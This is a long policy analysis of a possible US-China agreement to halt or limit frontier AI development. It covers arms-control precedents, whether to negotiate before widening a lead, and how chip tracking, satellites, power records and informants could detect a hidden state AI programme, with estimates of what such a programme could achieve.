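Nuclear arms control offers precedents for warning without a cap. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, but doesn't limit how many missiles either may test. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Albertson (2026), writing for the Atlantic Council, wants its successor to focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. These examples suggest that rivals can value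 advance notice for its own sake. But a missile launch is easy to detect, and announcing one reveals much less about a country's plans than announcing a training run would.

The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction by discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents and a regular "SI (superintelligence) Dialogue". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats these as confidence-building measures, without limits, verification or enforcement. Unlike Daley's declaration, which would be made before training starts, an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments should keep the option of restraining AI later, suggests an intermediate measure in which the two countries would tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their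 unreleased models have become. This would help each judge whether the other was close to building a dangerous system, and might prepare the way for inspections. However, each government would have to trust the other's account of its classified laboratories.

### Widening the lead before negotiating

Most American officials who oppose a deal now do so because they think the United States is winning. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could talk to China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). In September, David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said that China had already rejected a slower pace and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

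Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes a more careful argument for waiting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that at the two governments' only dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He concludes that Beijing will not bargain seriously while it thinks it can catch up. Tighter controls could end that hope, since China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Facing a large and growing gap, Beijing would value even modest limits on American AI. McGuire also expects that it would comply with a deal, for fear that superior American models would help detect and punish cheating.

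McGuire puts the current lead at eight months and thinks that strict controls could extend it to 18 or 24, roughly the two-year goal that Mahmood reports. It would take a while to get there. If American developers keep up their present pace and Chinese developers move at a fraction $r$ of it, the lead after $t$ months is

$$8 + (1-r)\,t$$

Even if Chinese progress stopped, the American lead would take 16 months to grow to 24 months. If the controls halved China's pace, that would take 32 months. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, American models would be 16 times as capable after 16 months and 256 times as capable after 32, though it is unclear what those multiples mean in practice. A halt after that would leave armed forces with much more powerful models than a halt agreed now, because nobody can reliably recall a finished model from a classified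 network. Beijing might agree to a deal sooner. Mahmood describes the hope that it would accept a poor deal early to avoid a worse one later.

The size of the American lead is also unclear. Mahmood cites estimates of six to twelve months, while *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says it has fallen to two or three months despite the controls. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic wants tighter controls and complains that Chinese rivals are catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Restrictions on chips do not directly prevent this. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues instead that people who expect China to win if America slows down overestimate Beijing's capabilities.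 Its title refers to a Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. A tiny lead would mean that the controls have not worked very well so far, while a large one would mean that the United States is already in a position to negotiate.

Daley's reasoning suggests a bigger problem, which is that the United States would be less willing to accept limits once it had its two-year lead, particularly if it had come to believe that the lead could be permanent. McGuire does not explain why Washington would then give up part of its advantage. China would notice this too, and would have good reason to doubt that the promised negotiation would ever happen.

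Chinese state media already describe the policy this way. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warns that talk of arms control could be used to lock in America's advantage, and says that pressure will make China develop its own technology faster. A government might abandon this public position if it were losing badly, but an American article, Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), also expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib would still use pressure, but as a bargaining chip for a deal that slows both sides.

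### Have rivals only made treaties as equals?

The argument about timing rests on Mahmood's claim that two powers have limited strategic arms by treaty only as equals or after one of them gave up trying to win. If this is true, a halt would be harder to negotiate while the United States is ahead. The lead-first strategy could then produce a deal only if China gave up trying to win, since widening the gap moves the two countries further from equality.

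Mahmood's examples are sound but incomplete. SALT II, START and New START, the main treaties on long-range nuclear weapons from 1979 onwards, set the same ceilings for Washington and Moscow, and the ABM Treaty gave both the same allowance of missile defences. But another agreement, signed with the ABM Treaty in 1972, set unequal limits. It froze the Soviet Union at about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States at 1,054, though the two were still roughly equal overall because the Americans had more bombers and more warheads per missile. The negotiators also had aims other than equality. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the ABM Treaty to show that governments often pursue several aims through a single agreement.

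The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is harder to reconcile with Mahmood's claim. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which had not given up and spent the next decade catching up. Yet both agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. McGuire cites the treaty, signed nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as arms control that worked, and attributes it to the fright the crisis gave both governments. A defender of Mahmood's claim could answer that the treaty was not limited to two countries and did little to restrain either arsenal, since testing continued underground. That is fair, but it implies that unequal rivals can agree on limits that leave their main programmes alone. Daley's declarations would be such a limit, unlike a halt.

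The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was far more unequal. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred every other member from having them, yet nearly every country joined. Many of the weaker states had an ally's protection or wanted help with nuclear power, and some did not want a bomb. The treaty is therefore a useful precedent for bringing small countries into an AI agreement, but a poor one for bringing in China.

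Other cases are hard to classify. In 2002 Russia signed a treaty reducing deployed warheads, even though the United States was abandoning the ABM Treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* says Moscow was "perfectly happy" to sign. Russia was nearly America's equal in warheads but far weaker in almost everything else, so a supporter of the claim could count the case under either heading. The second heading is especially loose, because whenever a weaker state signs, a supporter can say it must have decided it could not win.

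Some practitioners think a deal is possible before the two sides are equal. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate in December 2025 that new nuclear talks could "control a Chinese rush to parity" and called this "doable". She based her optimism on fifty years of diplomacy (Gottemoeller 2025). Her view is still a forecast, and McGuire notes that China has long refused serious arms control with the United States. Equality would not guarantee a deal either. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that leaders cannot agree to limits when compromising with an adversary would hurt them more at home than it helped them.

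A weaker power that accepts second place in a treaty may later leave it. In the naval treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain and to the United States, which could easily have outbuilt it. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. If China signed an AI agreement only because it was two years behind, its armed forces would have a similar reason to want to leave once they had caught up, or to try to catch up in secret.

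## Could a state hide a large AI programme?

Any armed force that tried to catch up in secret would need many chips, somewhere to house them, a lot of electricity and skilled staff. Foreign governments could look for all of these without entering the country. They could use their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms control treaties call "national technical means", as well as trade records, spies and defectors. Public research suggests that a new data centre with several hundred thousand chips would be very hard to hide, while one with a thousand chips would be fairly easy to hide.

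Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs: monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that owners have not declared. Under a halt, the limit would probably have to fall as training methods improve. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as the limit came down. The other two jobs would not get much harder. Inspectors who are in doubt about a declared site can always have the power cut, and only a handful of factories make AI chips, so governments could watch them all, or stop production if they had to. But a smaller hidden facility looks more like an ordinary building, and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to check.

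### Sales records and chip tracing

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

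A government could get around this limit by taking over chips that belong to a known company. Sales records also show who bought a chip but not where it is now. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's chips, or about three million. However, it looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with more staff and secret sources should be able to find many more.

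Chips that China makes for itself are harder to count because they don't appear in foreign sales records. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. A B300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the gap between the low and high figures for this one company is over 200,000 H100-equivalents.

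Governments have other records to search. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for sudden surges of chip imports in customs data and requiring banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks on arms exports before and after they ship. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on procurement documents published by the Chinese military, which record purchases of American chips. But a military is unlikely to publish documents about its most secret projects.

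In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a data centre could be anywhere. They also expect new training methods to let many separate data centres work as one, which would make the size of any single building less informative.

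New chips could report their approximate location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Existing chips would need an extra processor to do this, and Scher and Thiergart think that chips first need better protection against tampering.

### Smuggling as a test of chip accounting

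The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling into China is a good test of how well chips can be tracked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, which would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

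Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from allegations in court cases and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court, so Epoch AI reduces the total somewhat, then scales it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate has a median of about 530,000.

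The second method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies its estimate of the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by its estimate of the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 chips. The final figure combines the results of both methods.

The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling is the share it assumes comes to light. Its central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note gives 10% to 60%. At 10%, the true total would be ten times what investigators have found, while at 80% it would be only 25% more.

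Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. These figures only weakly confirm Epoch AI's, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's model of the black market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives such a wide range for the country's total compute that the writer hopes the US government has a better estimate in secret.

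Searches of trade records find only a tiny part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips over about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

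A halt could improve on this record. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the authorities there have no reason to look for them, whereas members of a halt would have to declare their chips and let monitors track new ones from the factory. Many smuggled chips are also probably in ordinary commercial data centres, which satellites may be able to spot. But monitors would have to start from today's records. The low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so if China left 300,000 chips out of its declaration, nobody could tell from the public counts.

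### Satellite images and heat

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite photographs mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large site needs rows of cooling towers or chillers (refrigeration units) on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can estimate the site's power use from the number and size of these units, and therefore roughly how many chips it could hold.

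Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), or around 10,000 H100 chips. This figure depends on a single 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may already do better than public research.

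The cut-off exists because cooling equipment becomes more ordinary as a site gets smaller. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

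Satellites would therefore be useless for enforcing the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft, because the sites they can reliably find are about 600 times larger. Even the container could exceed the draft's training ceiling in about ten months. At that scale, enforcement would have to depend on chip tracking and on people willing to talk.

Infrared cameras may help detect larger sites. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from computing hardware is hard to hide. Heat alone does not identify a data centre, though, since steelworks and paper mills also produce plenty of it. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

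In 1983 US satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach. The radar's type, location and direction were enough to establish the violation. A data centre's appearance is much less informative, because the same building could be used to train a prohibited model or run a permitted one.

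### Electricity use

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A hundred thousand H100s therefore need about 130 MW, and half a million need

$$500{,}000 \times 1.3\ \text{kW} = 650\ \text{MW}$$

That is about two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor, not counting cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 500 MW.

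Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200, the main Nvidia chip of the next generation, has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. A server with eight B200s draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so 200,000 of them could replace the half million H100s and use about 360 MW. An analyst who measured 650 MW at a site but did not know which chips were inside would have to allow for 500,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents.

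Either site would be conspicuous. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, which also use a lot of power around the clock. They average 75 MW, and the largest use up to 500 MW. A 10 MW site would attract much less attention. One 2023 estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size, and it probably misses many in China. Smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals can also use power this steadily.

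Utilities hold the detailed electricity records, so a foreign government would need either their cooperation or a spy to get them. It might still learn something from regional figures. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether officials were exaggerating, and Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar check for undeclared computing. They expect such rough measurements to catch only large violations. Power records are most useful when combined with photographs, because a building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 MW day and night deserves a closer look.

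Deliberate concealment would make all these methods less likely to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

### Spies and whistleblowers

An insider can reveal what a data centre is for, which a photograph or an electricity bill cannot. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well for many kinds of agreement. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for information, as the US financial regulator does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed wrongdoing at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A scientist in a classified programme has much more to fear than a whistleblower at a bank, and a government can stop its staff from contacting outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore also propose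 regular in-person interviews, which armed forces would have to permit.

A larger programme has more people who might talk. Suppose each employee has a one in a thousand chance per year of informing a foreign government. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

If each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, a programme with 50 employees would have only about a 5% chance of a leak that year. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the real rate can be far lower. At one in a thousand, about 40 of its estimated 40,000 or more employees would have talked every year, yet it stayed largely hidden for some 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Many employees knew little about the programme's purpose, and Soviet citizens could seldom travel abroad. A secret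 AI programme might leak sooner, particularly if it recruited former employees of commercial laboratories, but other governments could not count on that.

Intelligence agencies have also caught secret projects in time. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, before the plant had enriched any uranium. Those governments had been watching Iran's nuclear programme closely for years, whereas a government that nobody suspected would face less scrutiny.

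Intercepting communications is likely to be of limited use for detecting a training run, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect little of it to be visible from outside. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but agents first have to know where to put them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and fill the world with false information. If so, human sources will matter more.

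Several imperfect methods together can be fairly good. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding a site, power records 30% and human sources 20%, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 72\%$$

This calculation treats the methods as independent. A government that is good at keeping secrets from satellites is probably also good at keeping them from spies, so the real figure would be lower. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic, concluding that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide an illegal training operation spread across many sites. It assumes that MIRI's treaty is in force, which would give monitors much more information than national technical means alone.

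### Classified sites that already exist

A state could probably hide AI chips more easily at an existing classified site than in a new secret data centre. When a data centre is built in an empty field or building, analysts can compare photographs from before and after, watch the cooling equipment arrive, and notice a substation too large for the site's stated purpose. An existing classified site already has a power supply, cooling and guards, and an accepted explanation for them. If its operators replaced old computers with AI chips, the outside of the building might hardly change.

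The US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is visible in commercial satellite photographs, and press reports put its power supply at 65 MW. That could power about 50,000 H100 chips at 1.3 kW each, but the photographs do not show how many the site has, if any. Foreign analysts would therefore have to estimate what it could do, and a nervous government might assume the worst.

Public research on data centres is also least useful for military sites. Epoch AI confirms what it finds with building permits and company documents, which armed forces rarely publish. Secrecy at a military site is not evidence of a violation either. Under a halt, an undeclared commercial data centre would be suspicious for that reason alone, but a military site could be declared and still leave monitors unsure what was inside.

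In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, bedwards speculates that a new military complex in south-west Beijing could contain a secret AI data centre. The complex covers about 1,500 acres and, according to the Financial Times, shows signs of underground construction. Its size and security would suit a military headquarters just as well as a data centre, so they are not evidence of AI work. Photographs cannot settle such a question; that would take a source inside or an inspection.

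### Plan A's estimate that 98.5% of chips could be found

The AI Futures Project is much more confident about finding chips than the public data alone would justify. Its paper *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the power demands of large data centres. If the total is 20.2 million, the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips.

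However, Alexander applies the percentage first to all the world's chips and then to China's alone. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is only 30,000. The choice of total matters because a hidden stock of 300,000 would be ten times larger.

The project's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins a year before the deal and diverts the compute competently, and that the United States enforces Plan A competently. On this basis, 1.5% of the world's chips is a cautious figure, since it is slightly above the top of the range. But the range is an untested forecast. The team's members had different intuitions about it while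 writing and remain very uncertain.

The smuggling estimates give some reason to doubt Plan A's estimate of how much compute would go missing. Epoch AI's median implies that about 3% of the world's compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, twice Plan A's figure. The two figures measure different things, since Plan A counts only the chips that would escape a determined search by both governments, and nobody has carried out such a search. But for Plan A's estimate to hold, the search would have to find most of the smuggled chips, including any that the Chinese government wanted to keep.

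The number of missing chips also depends on when the search begins. In Plan A's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's count. 1.4% of that stock would be 2.8 million, although the covert Chinese project in the story has about 500,000. The stock is already growing quickly. Feith cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, or more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An earlier agreement would leave fewer chips hidden, even if monitors got no better at finding them.

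## How far could a hidden programme get?

Hidden chips are useful to a government only if it can build something valuable with them. In Plan A's scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the AI Futures Project expects the hidden programme to be too slow to matter. Still, that is an enormous amount of computing power by 2025 standards. The programme's progress would depend mostly on how quickly a small secret team could improve its training methods.

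### Why the AI Futures Project expects slow progress

In the story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The open researchers therefore have 200 times as many chips as the hidden project. The AI Futures Project treats compute as a key driver of progress because developers need it to train large models and test new methods. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo says a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. The size of the hidden stock is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power already smuggled into China is higher.

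*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a government with 1.5% of the compute would need a decade or more to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and so gain a decisive advantage. The scenario also puts a covert project's chance of victory at less than 10%, in a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. To win, the project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough.

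These estimates depend on the rest of Plan A working. Monitors have to keep new chips away from the hidden project, and the legal laboratories have to improve their models mainly by adding chips rather than inventing better methods, because the hidden project can copy methods but not chips.

One reader was baffled that the hidden project in the story would need more than ten years, when the agreement takes effect about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. That year's work, however, would have used about 100 million chips. At the same efficiency, a project with 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do as much computing. An estimate of ten or fifteen years therefore already assumes that the secret team will find or copy much better methods.

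### What half a million chips could train

A programme can be far behind the legal laboratories and still be powerful. With the usual assumptions of $10^{15}$ operations a second per chip and 40% use, half a million H100s perform

$$500{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 6 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP a year}$$

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the compute used to train a model was about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The hidden programme could perform more than ten times that much computation in a year.

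Smaller hidden stocks could also train large models, though more slowly:

| Hidden H100s | FLOP a year | Time to repeat Llama 3.1 405B | Time to reach $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 110 days | 4 years |
| 30,000 | $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 37 days | 16 months |
| 100,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 11 days | 5 months |
| 500,000 | $6.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 2 days | 1 month |

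The second row is about 1.5% of the chips that China probably had at the end of 2025.

All these times are best cases, because they assume that every chip works on a single run over fast connections. A government that scattered its chips among small buildings to avoid detection by satellites would lose some of that speed. It would also need many of the chips for experiments. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most chips break after about five years of use. If half failed every five years and the government could not replace them, only 125,000 of 500,000 chips would still work after ten years. Those could still complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in under four months.

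A hidden programme that repeated the largest training run of 2025 with that year's methods would only produce a model about as good as those armed forces could lawfully keep. To get ahead, it would have to use much more compute on one model or find better methods.

### How quickly better methods could replace missing chips

Suppose better methods multiply the ability that developers get from each unit of compute by $g$ every year. The time a programme needs to make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips is

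$$t = \frac{\ln 200}{\ln g}$$

$t$ is about five years if efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's draft, and about three if it rises sixfold every year. The number of hidden chips makes little difference. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. That is three times the stock in the story, but it would save the programme only one year if efficiency triples annually.

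By the end of this period, the programme would be able to do what the open researchers could do on the day the halt began. That might put it in the lead under a fixed ceiling, but under Plan A the legal laboratories would have spent those years adding chips.

A small programme would probably not match either rate on its own. The estimate of a yearly tripling describes an entire industry, whose thousands of researchers had more chips for experiments every year and often read each other's results. A covert team would have far fewer people and a fixed or shrinking stock of chips. In the discussion under the announcement, a member of the AI Futures Project imagined a project with 100,000 chips whose methods became ten to a hundred times as efficient over about a decade. That is a gain of about 26% to 58% a year, and making up a 200-fold shortage would then take between 12 and 23 years.

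Most of the disagreement about hidden programmes is therefore about $g$. Someone who expects a secret team to keep up the whole industry's pace will think a halt gains three to five years, while someone who expects a small fraction of that pace will think it gains decades.

### How much compute AI research needs

If researchers can discover most improvements on a few chips, a shortage of chips should not slow a hidden team much. The best evidence in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that they can is a 2025 study by Barnett, his colleague at MIRI. Barnett estimated how much compute went into developing the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around $10^{21}$ FLOP in total.

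Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform $10^{21}$ operations in under four days. Half a million H100s could carry out about six million projects of that size a year, far more than any team could think up or interpret, so a shortage of good ideas would limit the hidden programme's work of this kind long before a shortage of chips did.

But Barnett's result is about successful innovations. Their inventors had probably tried other ideas that failed, and the companies that adopted the innovations could afford to test them again on a large scale. The result also does not measure how much each innovation contributed. If the other half produced most of the improvement, a programme limited to small experiments would miss most of it.

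There is some evidence that results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depends on how much compute the developer uses. Suppose a new design saves 5% of the compute in a small model and 80% in a very large one. A team that tested it only on small models might well discard it. Conversely, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, have said that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones.

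This is a strong reason to expect little from a programme with 1,000 chips, which would need three years to repeat Llama 3.1 405B's training run once. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a programme with 500,000 chips, which could test its ideas at the scale of the largest models of 2025. It still could not discover methods that help only at the scale of 2029.

A simple model shows how much depends on this question. Suppose the speed at which researchers improve their methods is proportional to their compute raised to the power $a$. A programme with 1/200 of the chips, but equally good researchers in equal numbers, would improve its methods $200^{a}$ times more slowly than the open laboratories had. If those laboratories tripled their efficiency every year, the hidden programme would make up its shortage in

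$$t = \frac{\ln 200}{\ln 3} \times 200^{a}\ \text{years}$$

That is about 8 years if $a$ is 0.1, 14 years if it is 0.2 and 68 years if it is 0.5, so the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is plausible even if compute matters only moderately. But nobody outside the laboratories can say what the right value is. Scher writes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established", and that earlier studies disagree.

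A discovery could also make today's methods obsolete. Some estimates put the human brain's computing rate at about $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly that of one H100, and a person learns from far less text than a language model does. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who wanted advanced research kept secret expects such a discovery to work on modest hardware, and says that the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees. Another participant doubted this, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the first commenter is right, the number of chips would not decide the outcome, whether it was 500,000 or 100 million, and many groups could use the discovery, including a hidden programme.

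### AI systems that do the research

A covert programme's shortage of people might matter less if AI could do the research. When Scher wrote in June 2026, the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, but people still played an important part. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028.

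Suppose a hidden programme had a model that could do a researcher's job, and that each copy needed its own server with eight H100s. If the programme used half of its 500,000 chips, it could run about 31,000 copies, six times the technical staff of today's leading AI companies. The copies would work around the clock and would not defect or talk to journalists. In practice one server can often run many copies at once, though a very large model might need several servers.

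The more chips a hidden programme uses to run AI researchers, the fewer it has for experiments. If experiments are what limits progress, tens of thousands of extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the remaining chips. If ideas and programming are the limit, automation could greatly speed up a small programme. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help in either case.

How far a hidden programme could get would therefore depend heavily on when the halt began. A member of the AI Futures Project thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started after AI had taken over AI research, because a government might already have a copy of a model capable of doing it. An earlier halt would leave the government with human researchers and weaker tools. For the same reason, the countries in *AI 2040* agree that the models they release to the public should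 be bad at AI research. Scher also wants to stop models that are good at AI research from spreading, but neither measure would prevent a defence ministry from using a model it had already copied.

### Staff, published results and existing models

A secret programme needs people with rare skills until AI can replace them. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that if states made prohibited research a crime, the total effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. The estimate also applies better to private researchers than to state ones, since a government running a covert programme would be unlikely to prosecute its own staff. It could order scientists to take part, pay them well and tell them that a rival was running a covert programme too.

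Secrecy would still slow a hidden programme down. It could not advertise for staff or ask outside experts to check its work, and its managers would keep teams apart so that one defector could not reveal everything. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme still had only ordinary strains in its stockpiles in 1990.

A covert team could save effort by copying. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, and that slowing the United States therefore slows China too. A hidden Chinese programme would have no new American models to imitate under a complete halt, but it would have plenty under Plan A, because laboratories would have to publish how they train their models.

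In the scenario *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, meaning AI that goes on learning while it works. Experts around the world notice at once because the research is public. *AI 2040* says that pursuing the idea would be "a huge gift" to any covert project, and the American and Chinese presidents agree to ban it after a quarrel. By then, however, a secret team would have read the preliminary results and could continue the work.

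Some advances are harder to copy. A hidden team can learn a new network design from a paper in an afternoon, but it cannot so easily reproduce a huge collection of practice tasks for training models, or software that engineers have tuned to a particular chip. Methods that work only on enormous clusters would be of little use to it even if it understood them. Plan A's compulsory publication was also meant to slow the invention of new methods, since companies could no longer profit by keeping them secret. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's creators has since accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

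The programme could also start with any model whose weights its government had bought, stolen or downloaded, and train it further. This would avoid repeating the original training run and give the team a useful assistant from the first day. Another commenter worried that newly published techniques could make existing open models dangerous without much extra training. If that happened, comparing the hidden programme's chips with everyone else's would badly understate the threat, because the original developers would already have done most of the computing.

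### What a secret lead would be worth

The same hidden programme would be less dangerous under some halts than others. The AI Futures Project member who imagined 100,000 hidden chips thought they would give a covert team little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else also has excellent AI. They might give it a large advantage if the world had stopped development and dismantled its chip factories. After a decade of slow work, the team could be a few years from automating its research while nobody else had anything to match it.

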